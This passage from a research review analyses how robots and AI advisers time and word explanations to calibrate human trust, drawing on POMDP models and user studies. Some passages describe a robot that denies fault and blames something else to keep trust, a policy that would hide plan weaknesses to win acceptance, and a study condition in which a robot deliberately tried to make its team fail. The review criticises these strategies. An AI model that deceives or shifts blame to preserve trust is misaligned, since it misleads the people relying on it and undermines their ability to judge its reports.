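Most of that difference in compliance came from the turns without justifications. On the turns with them, compliance was 56%, compared with 49% at the equivalent moments when the system gave no justifications. If the rule triggered on about a quarter of turns, as in the videos, compliance on the remaining turns was about 92% when the system gave these justifications elsewhere and 77% when it did not. Justifying a few recommendations seems to have affected how people responded to the others, and a rule based only on the present turn does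 not account for this effect.

A trust-tracking policy could include this later effect but might attribute it to the wrong cause. Players who saw these justifications rated their trust at 4.1 out of 7, compared with 4.9 for those who saw none, though the difference was not significant. A model that treated compliance as evidence of trust would estimate that trust had risen.

The justifications also took less time than the rule assumes. Players who saw them took 1.35 seconds per move on average, versus 1.90 seconds without them. A clear explanation can save more time in deciding than it takes to read. But players who saw maps of the underlying probabilities took 2.9 seconds on justified turns, so an explanation's effect on speed depends on its form as well as when it is shown.

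### Tests of timing in 2025 and 2026

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) compared giving explanations depending on the user's trust with always giving them and never giving them. Participants answered each of 30 questions alone, then again after seeing advice from a simulated AI assistant. Members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients. After learning the correct answer to each question, participants rated their trust in the assistant from 0 to 10.

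When trust was below 5, the adaptive assistant added a supporting explanation to its advice. In a separate experiment, when trust was above 8, it added a counter-explanation with reasons its advice might be wrong. The table shows the range of improvements over no explanation at those trust levels, across the three versions of the task.

| | Supporting explanation, low trust | Counter-explanation, high trust |
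|---|---|---|
| Error it is meant to reduce | Rejecting correct advice | Accepting wrong advice |
| Reduction in that error | 13–31% | 10–23% |
| Reduction in both errors combined | 9–38% | 19–36% |
| Improvement in final accuracy | 10–19% | 8–20% |

These figures cover only questions on which the participant and the assistant initially disagreed. The gains were smaller across all such disagreements, because most did not occur at extreme levels of trust. Using both kinds of explanation in the same session worked better than using either alone.

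When the assistant always gave supporting explanations, doctors' accuracy fell, and in one version of the science task people with low trust rejected more correct advice. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people saw too many misleading explanations. An assistant that is right 71% of the time and explains every answer will give explanations for about nine wrong answers in 30 questions. Participants also had to wait 15 seconds before answering whenever a supporting explanation appeared, which adds up to seven and a half minutes over 30 questions.

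This is good evidence for adapting explanations to trust, but the adaptive assistant also explained less often than the one that always explained. Adding a group that received the same number of explanations at random moments would separate the effect of adapting to trust from the effect of explaining less often. The content of the explanations may not be essential, since making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced overreliance when their trust was high. However, a message that the AI was "thinking" did not help when trust was low.

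*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026) included a control for timing, though it studied language model support in general. Participants rated the system as more efficient, dependable and benevolent when its help was well timed than when it was deliberately mistimed or came at random.

Other designs trigger explanations in response to events in the task. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), a game-playing agent at first displayed its current subtask all the time. Eight students who tried it found the constant messages overwhelming, partly because the agent often switched subtasks briefly without changing what it did. The researchers then had it announce only real changes of subtask. Their main experiment compared text, audio and no explanation, so it did not test this timing.

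*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) proposes giving brief summaries when workload is high and more detail when people are calm and trusting. The proposal is untested, and it handles trust differently from Srinivasan and Thomason, who had success giving supporting explanations to people with low trust. The two approaches could be compatible if the extra detail helped trusting people check the system's advice instead of making that advice more persuasive.

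An explanation may also take time to have an effect. In *When Robots Say No* (Webb, Huang and colleagues, 2025), 38 people played a firefighting game in which a robot teammate declined to help immediately. Trust fell by a similar amount whether or not the robot explained its refusal, but it recovered better when the robot had explained. A system that judged the explanation by the person's next response would wrongly conclude that the explanation had failed. But *Trustworthy Conflict Resolution in Human-Robot Interaction* (Welzel, Wohlrab and Obaid, 2025) found no significant effect on trust when a robot explained itself during conflicts, whereas giving users more control did increase trust.

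All the trust-dependent explanations in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiments relied on people reporting their trust after every question. The researchers also tried to predict low and high trust from the interactions alone, using simple rules and trained models, but none was accurate enough. A POMDP would have to make the same kind of inference from similar evidence. Rerunning their experiment with explanations based on reported trust for one group and on the POMDP's belief for another would show how much of the benefit remains when the system has to infer trust.

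## Choosing what an explanation says and for whom

After a system decides to explain itself, it still has to choose what to tell the person. Designers often write the messages in advance. A robot that plans with a POMDP can instead generate them from the model it uses to choose actions, which already contains its reasons as numbers.

### Turning a POMDP into sentences

In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016) built a simulated reconnaissance robot that scans buildings for chemical weapons and gunmen, then declares each one safe or dangerous. Its human teammate decides whether to put on protective gear before going in. The hidden state in the robot's POMDP is the danger in each building, not the teammate's trust, so the robot explains itself in the same way to everyone.

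Each part of the model has a sentence template, which the robot fills in with its current values.

| Part of the POMDP | What the robot works out | Content of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The declaration with the highest expected reward | The doctor's office is safe |
| Belief | The probability that the declaration is right | The robot is 67% confident |
| Observation | The latest sensor readings | The sensors have found traces of chemicals |
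| Observation probabilities | How often a sensor is wrong | The camera misses gunmen 30% of the time |
| Transition probabilities | The chance of each outcome, averaged over the belief | Entering without gear carries a 33% risk of injury |
| Reward | Whether the result is good or bad for each goal | The gear will slow the teammate down a little |

An invented example shows how the belief and observation sentences differ. Suppose half of all buildings contain gunmen. The camera misses them 30% of the time but never gives a false alarm. The microphone picks up suspicious talk in 50% of buildings with gunmen and in 20% of those without. If the camera finds nothing and the conversation seems friendly, the probability that the building is safe is

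$$\frac{0.5\times1\times0.8}{0.5\times1\times0.8+0.5\times0.3\times0.5}\approx84\%$$

If the conversation is suspicious, the same calculation gives 57%. A confidence statement reports that number, while an observation statement reports the two readings, which the teammate then has to combine.

Both kinds of sentence describe the robot's model, which may be wrong. A robot that assumed its camera missed only 5% of gunmen would report 89% confidence after the suspicious conversation, when the right figure is 57%.

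### Testing the explanations

Wang and colleagues tested the sentences online. Each participant searched eight buildings in each of three missions, always with the same version of the robot. One version was always right, while the other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so about one in six of its declarations was wrong. Entering a dangerous building without gear was fatal and sent the team back to the start, but the gear took 30 seconds to put on and 30 to take off.

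Some robots gave only their decision. Others also gave a confidence level, the readings from a chemical sensor and a camera, or the readings from those two sensors and a microphone. The results cover 202 people.

| Robot | Explanation | Trust in its ability (1 to 7) | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty camera | None | 4.31 | 74% | 72% |
| Faulty camera | Two sensors | 4.28 | 77% | 74% |
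| Faulty camera | Three sensors | 6.07 | 82% | 87% |
| Faulty camera | Confidence | 6.15 | 85% | 92% |
| Always right | None | 6.39 | 93% | 93% |
| Always right | Three sensors | 6.57 | 93% | 93% |
| Always right | Confidence | 6.18 | 88% | 88% |

With the faulty robot, confidence levels and three-sensor readings significantly increased both trust and correct decisions, but two-sensor readings did not significantly increase either. Participants could learn from the two-sensor readings that the camera was unreliable, but not whether a particular building contained gunmen. The third sensor, a microphone, gave independent evidence about the gunmen. With the robot that was always right, no explanation made a significant difference.

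Participants trusted the faulty robot that explained itself nearly as much as the perfect robot that did not. If the trust score measures how often people think the robot is right, this is overtrust. Wang, Pynadath and Hill report most of the same data in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* and suggest that people may have trusted the robot more because the explanations made it more useful. A robot that is sometimes wrong is a better teammate if it shows when it is in doubt.

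The comparison between giving explanations and giving none has two weaknesses. The no-explanation groups came from an earlier round of recruitment than the confidence and three-sensor groups, so participants were not randomly assigned between them. All 18 people with incomplete records had also been receiving explanations. If they gave up because the messages annoyed them, the remaining participants make the explanations look better than they were.

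### Persuading people or helping them judge

Compliance and correct decisions together show whether an explanation merely persuades people or also helps them tell good advice from bad. Let $r$ be the share of recommendations that are right, $x$ the chance that a person follows a right one, and $y$ the chance that they follow a wrong one. With only two choices, rejecting a wrong recommendation is a correct decision, so overall compliance $C$ and the share of correct decisions $K$ are

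$$C=rx+(1-r)y,\qquad K=rx+(1-r)(1-y)$$

Solving for the two chances gives

$$x=\frac{C+K-(1-r)}{2r},\qquad y=\frac12+\frac{C-K}{2(1-r)}$$

These formulas can also be applied to a later experiment. In *Is It My looks?*, Wang, Pynadath and colleagues asked 61 students at a US military college to work with eight robots in turn, each for a mission of 15 buildings. Every robot was wrong about three buildings, and half of the robots stated their confidence. An injury delayed the team by three minutes. The gear took 40 seconds to put on and take off, so wearing it in every building would have used up the ten minutes allowed for a mission.

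| | No explanation | Confidence statement |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |
| Felt understanding of the robot (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Named the faulty component | 41% | 28% |

All of these differences are statistically significant. Wang and colleagues note that compliance with confidence statements was close to the robot's 80% accuracy, and treat this as a sign of calibrated trust. The match alone is weak evidence, because someone who followed 80% of recommendations at random would be right only $0.8\times0.8+0.2\times0.2=68\%$ of the time. The 85.1% rate of correct decisions is more convincing, because students would have reached only 80% by always following the robot. The statements must therefore have helped them decide when not to follow it.

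The next table gives the approximate chances of following right and wrong recommendations. The chances are approximate because restarted missions change the mix of recommendations people see, and because the calculation assumes that both experiments scored decisions the same way.

| Experiment | Explanation | Follows right recommendations | Follows wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online, faulty robot | None | 78% | 57% |
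| Online, faulty robot | Two sensors | 81% | 59% |
| Online, faulty robot | Three sensors | 91% | 34% |
| Online, faulty robot | Confidence | 96% | 28% |
| Military college | None | 86% | about 100% |
| Military college | Confidence | 90% | 35% |

Confidence statements corrected opposite mistakes in the two experiments. In the online experiment, people without explanations rejected a lot of good advice. Confidence statements raised the share of correct decisions by 20 percentage points, about 15 of which came from people following more of the good advice. In the other experiment, students without explanations followed almost every wrong recommendation, perhaps because the time limit made them glad to be told "safe". Confidence statements raised their share of correct decisions by 16 points, about 13 of which came from rejecting bad advice.

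The rule for deciding when to explain can take this into account. In the previous section, an explanation was worth giving if it increased compliance enough to justify its cost $c$. Let $g$ be what the team gains when the person follows right advice instead of rejecting it, and $l$ what it loses when they follow wrong advice. If an explanation changes the two chances from $x_0$ and $y_0$ to $x_1$ and $y_1$, it is worth giving when

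$$r(x_1-x_0)\,g+(1-r)(y_0-y_1)\,l>c$$

Explanations that are merely persuasive raise both $x$ and $y$, so the second term reduces their value. If $l$ is much larger than $g$, as when wrongly advising that something is safe would be fatal, a persuasive explanation can do harm even when the advice is usually right.

The students' reported trust rose by two points while their compliance fell, so a POMDP that inferred trust from compliance would wrongly infer that their trust had fallen. A designer could reduce this error by making the human action model depend on both trust and the stated confidence. Following a recommendation made with 57% confidence would then be stronger evidence of trust than following one made with 95%, and rejecting the 57% recommendation would be weaker evidence of distrust.

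The last two rows of the students' results show that, with confidence statements, the students felt they understood the robot better, but fewer could name the part that needed repair. Wang and colleagues suggest that the students relied on the percentage and stopped looking for the cause of the errors. A percentage is enough for someone who only has to choose whether to wear the gear, but someone who has to fix the robot needs the sensor readings.

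### Messages after a failure

A robot's message after a failure may affect whether the person relies on it next time. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* studies four kinds of message. Participants in an online hospital task either let a robot deliver medicine or drove it themselves, then counted coloured shapes that stood for medicines. When the robot drove itself, it succeeded 75% of the time. Mangalindan and colleagues recruited 19 people, analysed the 60 deliveries of 16 of them, and used an input-output hidden Markov model (IOHMM) to estimate how trust changed.

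| Message after a failure | Example of its content | High trust stays high | Low trust turns high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial | The robot had the wrong room information | 0.88 | 0 |
| Short explanation | It mixed up the room numbers | 0.83 | 0 |
| Long explanation | A smudge on the camera confused it, and staff have cleaned the lens | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| Apology with promise | It is sorry and will not let this happen again | 0.67 | 0.04 |

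Taken at face value, the estimates imply that the best message depends on the belief $b$ that the person's trust was high when the robot failed. The probability that trust is high afterwards is $0.83b$ with a short explanation and $0.10+0.64b$ with a long one, so the long explanation is better when $b$ is below about 0.53. An apology with a promise is worse than the long explanation at every value of $b$.

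The sample is too small to support such a rule. If simple and complex deliveries were equally common, the fitted probabilities imply roughly 165 failures in the whole experiment. That is about 40 for each message, of which perhaps 25 involved people with high trust and 16 people with low trust. The recovery rate of 0.10 therefore represents fewer than two recoveries. If the true rate were 0.05, the threshold would fall from 0.53 to 0.36. The difference between denial and a short explanation is about one failure in 25. Even if the researchers had observed trust directly, the difference between denial and an apology would be less than two standard errors, and they had to infer trust, which adds more uncertainty.

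Every failure came with a message, so the experiment cannot show whether any message is better than silence. A successful delivery raises trust from low to high with an estimated probability of 0.21, twice the probability for the best message. The messages also differ in more than type. The long explanations add that someone has fixed or is fixing the fault, which is close to a promise, and the denials also explain the failure by blaming something else.

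The scoring raises a different problem. A successful delivery by the robot earned 50 points, a failed one lost 100, and driving the robot by hand earned 30. Letting the robot deliver was therefore worth

$$0.75\times50-0.25\times100=12.5$$

points on average, and it would have needed a success rate of about 87% to match manual delivery. By this measure, participants who relied on the robot were trusting it too much. People with high trust let it deliver about 96% of the time and people with low trust about 49%, so keeping someone's trust high loses the team about 8 points at the next delivery. A policy that maximised the score would prefer whatever message lowered trust. Relying on the robot makes sense only if the time and effort it saves are worth at least 17.5 points, which the score leaves out.

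Mangalindan and colleagues have not yet tested a policy for choosing among the messages, but they plan to develop one and try it on people while estimating their trust. They reject denial when the robot is at fault, because it hides the truth and shifts the blame, but they accept a truthful denial, such as a robot correctly reporting that nobody was there to receive the delivery. A solver that rewards trust would not make this distinction and would choose denial whenever the person probably trusts the robot. The designer therefore has to make denial available only when the robot has evidence that something else caused the failure.

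Other experiments give further reasons to be wary of the 0.88. In the laboratory study *Would You Trust Me Now?*, Mélot-Chesnel and De Graaf found that denial made people more uncomfortable than an apology or compensation did. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) summarises research in which denial was, under some conditions, worse for trust than no attempt at repair. A person may rely on a robot for one more delivery and still dislike its excuse.

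Results for apologies and promises also vary. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), a robot apologised with a sad face after a scripted failure. In a delivery task, trust fell from 76.5 to 57.0 on a 100-point scale after the failure, then rose to 65.6 after the apology, recovering 44% of the loss. In an information-gathering task, it recovered 38% of the loss. Some of this recovery might have happened without the apology. In the experiment at the military college, half of the robots admitted each mistake and promised to update their software after the mission, which had no significant overall effect on trust. Wang and colleagues note that the students worked with each robot for only one mission, so they never saw whether it kept its promise.

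Participants in the medicine study could not check the promises either, because each delivery was made by a robot with a new name. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (2026) reviews earlier research which found that a robot that makes a promise and then fails again loses more trust than one that stayed silent. Other messages also work less well after repeated mistakes. The World Economic Forum (2023) reports an experiment with 240 people in which none of the robots' apologies, denials, explanations or promises fully restored trust after three mistakes.

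The medicine model cannot represent these effects because its trust dynamics depend only on the latest event. A designer could add to the state whether the robot has an outstanding promise and how many times it has failed. The robot can observe and easily record both, but each combination would need its own probabilities, and the medicine study has too little data even for the four messages.

### Explaining a refusal

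A robot may also disappoint someone by doing the right thing. In the firefighting game of Webb and colleagues, the robot refused a request because it was helping someone leave the building, which the player could not see. It told half of the 38 players only that it was busy and gave the others the real reason. In both cases it came back after 30 seconds, and the rest of the game was the same. Explaining the refusal did not prevent the initial drop in trust, but it helped trust recover later.

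| Average trust (1 to 10) | "I'm busy" | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before the refusal | 8.11 | 7.95 |
| Just after the refusal | 4.26 | 4.74 |
| End of the game | 6.21 | 7.89 |

The difference at the end is statistically significant (p = 0.026). In a two-level trust model, this delayed benefit would mean that the message changes how later events affect trust. The model would miss most of the benefit if the trust dynamics for each success did not depend on what the robot had told the person earlier. Adding a visible record of whether the robot explained its last refusal would let the probability of recovery depend on that explanation.

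The longer trust questionnaire, which players filled in before and after the game, gives less support. Scores fell by 5.8 points out of 100 when the robot gave its reason and by 6.4 when it did not. Webb and colleagues emphasise that only the second fall was statistically significant, but the two falls are almost the same size. The study also compared a full reason with a curt one, so we cannot tell whether the facts or the politer wording made the difference.

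### Explaining before or after acting

Whether an explanation helps may depend on whether it comes before or after the action. *Look Who's Talking Now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 32 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself, and each person took four drives with three unexpected events in each. In one drive, the car gave no explanations. In another, it explained each action seven seconds beforehand, for example by saying it was changing route because of traffic ahead. In a third, it explained each action within a second after acting. In the fourth, it explained what it proposed to do and then asked for permission.

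Trust ratings were highest when the explanation came first, significantly higher than with no explanation (p = 0.013), a late explanation (p = 0.018) or a request for permission (p = 0.04). When Du and colleagues averaged the early and late explanations, trust was not significantly higher than with no explanation (p = 0.48). Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the drives.

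An early explanation gives a warning as well as a reason, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. A plain tone seven seconds before each manoeuvre might have reassured people just as much. The events also differed between conditions. For example, the car slowed for an oversized vehicle only in the drive with early explanations, and it changed lanes around a stopped truck only in the drive with late ones. These differences may have caused some of the difference in trust.

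The car that asked for permission gave people more control but did not increase their trust ratings, and they judged it less intelligent than the car that explained and then acted. But when they ranked the four drives by trust at the end, they placed these two cars about equally high. A request for permission resembles the shelf robot's request for help, and Mangalindan and colleagues suggest that asking for help can make a robot seem cautious. Asking may seem cautious when the task is visibly hard, but incompetent when the person expects the machine to manage alone.

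The simulated car always acted reasonably, and people were told not to take over. The experiment therefore measured how people felt about the car, not whether early explanations helped them stop a mistake. Giving people the chance to stop a mistake is, in principle, a large advantage of explaining first. Someone who learns that the shelf robot is about to reach behind an obstacle because it has detected a clear path can object if the path is not clear. The robot then gets an observation about both the task and the person before anything has gone wrong, while an explanation after a collision can affect only later items.

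### Finding out what the user needs to know

The best content also depends on what the person already knows, and several recent systems adapt to this. *SNAPE-PM* (2025) builds a model of the listener from their feedback and chooses what to explain using an MDP that changes as that model changes. *Personalised Explanations in Long-term Human-Robot Interactions* (2025) describes a language model that uses a memory of the user to adjust the level of detail.

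*Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis et al., 2026) uses a POMDP for a similar purpose. Its system, COMPASS, explains plans for teams of robots and people. The hidden state is the user's attention and understanding, which a separate predictor estimates. The policy chooses the explanation's detail, tone and format, and a language model writes it. The reward depends on how often users with the same professional background have accepted each option. In a demonstration, the estimated rate at which AI experts accept paragraphs fell from 77% to 38% after repeated rejections, and the policy switched to step-by-step lists.

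In a study with 32 people, AI experts and non-experts raised their ratings for an adapted explanation more often than they lowered them, while the four experts in finance and management lowered theirs more often. The adapted version followed preferences that participants had just stated, so the study did not test whether the POMDP could infer them. Using acceptance as the reward is also risky, because a confident paragraph that hides a weakness in the plan may be easier to accept than a list that exposes it.

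*Not all users are the same* (Soni, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2021) focuses on users' mistaken beliefs. A rescue robot shows a supervisor its plan step by step, and the supervisor labels each step so far as expected or unexpected. There are five types of supervisor, each with two mistaken beliefs. For example, type B thinks that picking up a first-aid kit is a waste of effort and that the robot cannot safely cross a fence. Type E thinks that refuelling is a waste of effort and that the robot cannot safely cross a puddle. The robot can send messages that correct these beliefs, but it is not told which type of supervisor it has.

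The hidden state is the supervisor's type, $t$, which never changes. The visible state records the steps shown, the labels and the messages sent. Each message subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward, and each step that the supervisor labels unexpected subtracts 1. After every display, the robot updates its belief:

$$b'(t)\propto b(t)\prod_i P(l_i\mid \tau_i,E,t)$$

Here $l_i$ is the label for step $\tau_i$, and $E$ is the set of messages sent so far. The product assumes that the supervisor labels each step independently.

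Suppose only types B and E are possible and the robot gives B a probability of 80%. It is about to show two steps, picking up the first-aid kit and refuelling. It could correct both mistakes now, correct only the one about the kit, or send nothing and wait for the labels. If a step is unexpected, the robot sends the missing message before the next display. With $\lambda=1$ and error-free labels, the expected losses are as follows.

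| Messages sent with the two steps | Loss if type B | Loss if type E | Average loss | What the labels reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kit and refuelling | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | Nothing |
| Kit only | 1 | 3 | 1.4 | The type |
| None | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | The type |

Sending only the message about the kit is the best choice. It gives a type B supervisor everything they need and leaves refuelling unexplained, which only type E will find strange. If the supervisor labels both steps as expected, the robot has informed them and learned their type. If they label refuelling as unexpected, the robot has wasted a message but now knows which one to send next. If the robot sent both messages, every supervisor would find both steps reasonable, and the robot would learn nothing to help it explain the fence or the puddle later.

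Real labels contain errors. If each label matches the type's understanding 98% of the time, two "expected" labels raise the belief in type B from 80% to 99.5%. If the supervisor instead labels only refuelling "unexpected", the belief in type E rises from 20% to 92%. The best choice also depends on $\lambda$. With equal beliefs in the two types, it is best to correct both mistakes when $\lambda$ is below 1 and to wait for the labels when $\lambda$ is above 1.

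The printed update could make the robot too certain. At every display, it multiplies in the labels for all the steps, but the interface in Soni and colleagues' user study carried old labels forward unless the person changed them. An accidental click would then count as new evidence each time. At 98% accuracy, a label that separates two types changes their odds by a factor of 49, or by more than 100,000 if it is counted three times. Updating only on new or changed labels would reduce this problem.

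To find the types, the system collects labels from observers and works out the smallest set of messages that would satisfy each observer. It then groups observers who need similar messages, and stops adding groups when another would do little to reduce disagreement within them. With simulated observers, this recovered the five rescue types.

In simulations of the rescue task with $\lambda=1$, a robot that knew the supervisor's type lost 1.73 points on average. One that inferred the type using the Q-MDP approximation lost 0.93 points more, and one that treated all supervisors as a single type lost 12.06 more. A solver that looked two steps ahead did no better than Q-MDP, which ignores the value of gathering information. Soni and colleagues had expected this, because the supervisor's labels correct a wrong guess about their type even when the robot has not planned to test that guess.

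They then compared personalised explanations with ones designed to satisfy all five types at once, using 20 people for each.

| Average per person | Explanations for all types | Personalised explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Time to evaluate the plan | 120 s | 101 s |
| Steps still unexpected at the end | 1.45 | 0.65 |
| Quiz on the corrected facts (out of 4) | 2.60 | 3.45 |

All three differences are statistically significant, with p-values between 0.02 and 0.04. The second row is the most surprising, because the general explanations should also have made every step reasonable. Participants seem to have missed or forgotten facts they needed when these were mixed in with corrections to mistakes they had never made.

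However, the participants were playing roles. The researchers told each person which mistaken beliefs to hold and checked that they remembered them, and the robot's model of each type came from simulated users with exactly those beliefs. The study therefore supports giving people only the corrections they need when the types are known. A real supervisor might doubt both the first-aid kit and the puddle. That combination matches none of the five types, so the robot would have to explain the plan as if the supervisor belonged to the closest one.

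## Choosing between acting, asking and explaining in one model

The POMDP in *When To Seek Help* lets the shelf robot attempt an item or ask for help, while the trust-workload policy of Akash and colleagues decides only how much information to display. A robot that can both ask and explain could respond to a wary supervisor by asking for help, which makes the supervisor's trust matter less because the supervisor does the work. It could instead explain itself to try to raise trust enough to do the work itself.

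### Adding an explanation to the shelf robot

The explanation in this example is invented, but the rewards and reliance rates come from the shelf study. The robot reaches a hard item with a belief of 0.5 that trust is high. Before moving, it can show the supervisor the path it plans for the arm. Suppose this makes a wary supervisor trusting 70% of the time and never makes a trusting one wary. The belief then rises to 0.85. Explaining subtracts $c$ points from the reward for the time and attention it takes.

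| Choice | Chance that the supervisor relies on the attempt | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | 68.5% | 0.86 |
| Ask | – | 1 |
| Explain, then attempt | 86% | $1.08-c$ |

Explaining beats asking only if $c$ is below about 0.08. Without the option to ask, explaining would be worthwhile for $c$ up to 0.22, the difference between the two attempts. A designer who compares explanations only with silence could therefore overestimate their value.

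The best choice at other beliefs depends on the cost:

| Cost of explaining | Ask | Explain, then attempt | Attempt without explaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Belief below 0.19 | 0.19 to 0.96 | Above 0.96 |
| 0.05 | Below 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.89 | Above 0.89 |
| 0.10 | Below 0.61 | 0.61 to 0.78 | Above 0.78 |
| More than 0.12 | Below 0.73 | Never | Above 0.73 |

Two thresholds replace the single threshold of 0.73, and the system explains itself when the probability that trust is high falls between them. Below that range, too many supervisors would still be wary after an explanation, and above it, few need one.

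The 70% figure is optimistic compared with the earlier estimates of 13% for a request on a hard item and 10% for the best message after a failed delivery. If the explanation worked 13% of the time, the robot should never use it at a belief of 0.5, even if explaining carried no penalty. At that belief, the explanation would have to win over at least 45% of wary supervisors to match asking.

These figures cover only the current item. If the extra trust lasts and the next item is also hard, the explanation is worth up to about 0.18 to the robot at a belief of 0.5, rather than 0.08. But the supervisor may have learned only that this particular path is clear, in which case the limit is still 0.08.

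### Reliance rises but the success rate does not

The explanation changes what the supervisor does, but the arm still succeeds on 75% of the hard attempts it completes. Even with complete trust, an attempt is worth only 0.175 points more than asking, so no explanation of this kind can gain more than that.

The gain also disappears if the robot slightly overestimates its own ability. If its true success rate is 73%, explaining and then attempting is worth 0.96 points before subtracting the cost, which is already less than asking is worth. At 50%, each attempt the user allows loses half a point on average, so an explanation that increases reliance makes the result worse.

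*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites a study in which explanations from language models made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when sources were shown or when the explanation contained inconsistencies.

An explanation that also improves the supervisor's judgement is worth much more. If $x$ and $y$ are now the chances that the supervisor allows an attempt that would succeed and one that would fail, the attempt is worth

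$$0.75\times3x-0.25\times4y=2.25x-y$$

In the example, $x$ and $y$ are both 0.86. If seeing the planned path also let the supervisor stop half of the failures they would otherwise allow, $y$ would fall to 0.43 and the attempt would be worth about 1.51. The robot could then lose up to half a point by explaining and still do better than by asking.

### A disclaimer, a request or neither

Herse and colleagues, at the University of Technology Sydney and other Australian universities, built a POMDP with a similar set of choices. They used it to choose how a recommender presents its advice on whether an X-ray shows viral pneumonia. The recommender can add a disclaimer that something about the image may affect its decision, ask the person for more information, or do neither.

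The data come from 118 people in an online experiment, after the researchers excluded 35 others for not taking the task seriously. Each person judged an image, saw one of the three presentations and then the recommendation, and gave a final answer. The recommender was right 60% of the time. People changed their answer in 26% of cases with no added message, 23% with the disclaimer and 22% after the request, so both messages slightly reduced reliance.

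The request differs from the shelf robot's because people's answers never affected the recommendation. People ticked the features they had noticed, such as white spots or clouding. The experiment therefore measured how a request changes the person's behaviour when it lacks the benefit that would normally justify asking.

The model has three levels of trust and infers them using signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the share of correct recommendations a person accepts, $F$ the share of incorrect ones they accept, and $z$ the function that converts a proportion into a standard normal score. Then

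$$d'=z(H)-z(F),\qquad k=-\tfrac12\big[z(H)+z(F)\big]$$

Sensitivity, $d'$, measures how well the person tells good advice from bad. Bias, $k$, is negative when they tend to accept advice, and the model uses it as evidence of trust. Two invented people show the difference:

| | Accepts correct advice | Accepts incorrect advice | $d'$ | $k$ | Accuracy if advice is right 60% of the time | Accuracy if it is right 50% of the time |
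|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 60% | 40% | 0.51 | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Person B | 80% | 63% | 0.51 | −0.59 | 63% | 58.5% |

They judge the advice equally well, but B is more willing to accept it. This helps when the recommender is right 60% of the time and hurts when it is right 50% of the time, so the best level of trust depends on the recommender's accuracy.

Herse and colleagues tested the POMDP on simulated people based on the participants. It averaged 63% accuracy, compared with 58% for a recommender that never added a message and 55% for one that chose at random. Someone who accepted every recommendation would have scored 60%, only about three percentage points below the POMDP.

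The POMDP learned from practice images on which the recommender was right 50% of the time, but it was right on 60% of the test images. As the two invented people show, a reward based on the practice images can favour less trust than is best for the test. Each practice batch also had only ten images, so chance alone would typically change a person's score by about 20 percentage points from one batch to the next.

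The simulation also leaves out how trust changes over time. Each simulated person has a fixed sensitivity and bias for every combination of message and difficulty, regardless of what they saw earlier. The task is therefore mainly to discover which message suits each person, and a much simpler program could try all three and keep the best. The POMDP had 100 rounds of 20 images to do this, while the real participants judged 60 images in all. The POMDP also looked only one step ahead, so it could not plan to change trust now to improve later decisions.

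### Interrupting, taking over and explaining

A robot can also choose how forcefully to intervene. In *Mixed-Initiative Human-Robot Teaming under Suboptimality with Online Bayesian Adaptation* (Natarajan, Xue and colleagues, 2024), people steered a robot across a frozen lake on an 8-by-8 grid. Some squares were holes, and slippery squares led to falls. The robot could carry out the person's move, block it or replace it with its own, and it could explain whenever it blocked or replaced a move. Blocking resembles asking because it returns the choice to the person.

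The person identified slippery squares on the lake with 90% accuracy in clear areas and 40% in fog, while the robot's accuracy was 75% everywhere. If their errors are independent, the person is right in 75% of disagreements about a clear square but only 18% of disagreements about a foggy one. The best human partner would therefore often overrule the robot in clear areas and follow it in fog.

The hidden part of the robot's model is the person's tendency to comply with its interventions. The robot starts with no data about the person and represents its uncertainty with beta distributions. These work like the running totals in Guo and colleagues' trust model, but they count compliance and resistance. To choose an action, the robot simulates many ways the game could continue. In these simulations, the person complies at the estimated rate and otherwise usually makes the move that seems best.

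Learning during the task avoids the long data collection that the shelf study required. But a compliance rate depends on the person's own knowledge as well as their trust. Someone who rightly refuses advice about several clear squares may seem likely to refuse it in the fog too, where following the robot's advice matters most.

In the first experiment, the robot used a fixed rule for when to intervene, and the researchers analysed data from 29 people who each played with five styles of intervention. Teams scored highest when the robot took control, yet most people liked that style least. Most preferred a robot that interrupted and explained. Explanations did not significantly improve the score, but the performance test had an estimated statistical power of only 37%, so it could have missed a useful effect. The researchers suggest the game may have been too simple for explanations to help.

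The second experiment compared the adaptive robot with the fixed rule and with an adaptive robot that tried to make the team fail. Among the 25 people analysed, the helpful adaptive robot achieved the highest scores and the highest trust ratings, and 68% preferred it to the other two. This is better evidence than a simulation, but the adaptive robot also searched further ahead than the fixed rule. A planner with the same search and no model of the person did worse in simulation, but it wasn't tested with people, so we can't tell from the human results how much of the gain came from estimating compliance.

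The score also contained no penalty for interrupting, taking control or explaining. Natarajan and colleagues warn that people may stop using a robot that always takes control, but their planner would not account for that.

### Using trust to avoid costly explanations

In the shelf example, the robot spends effort on an explanation to make the supervisor more likely to allow the next attempt. *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023) considers a longer series of tasks in which trust also determines whether the supervisor watches. The supervisor's understanding of the task differs from the robot's and is partly mistaken. The robot can follow the plan the supervisor expects, follow a more efficient plan that may surprise them, or compromise between the two. It can also explain an efficient plan first so that the supervisor expects it, but the explanation takes extra effort.

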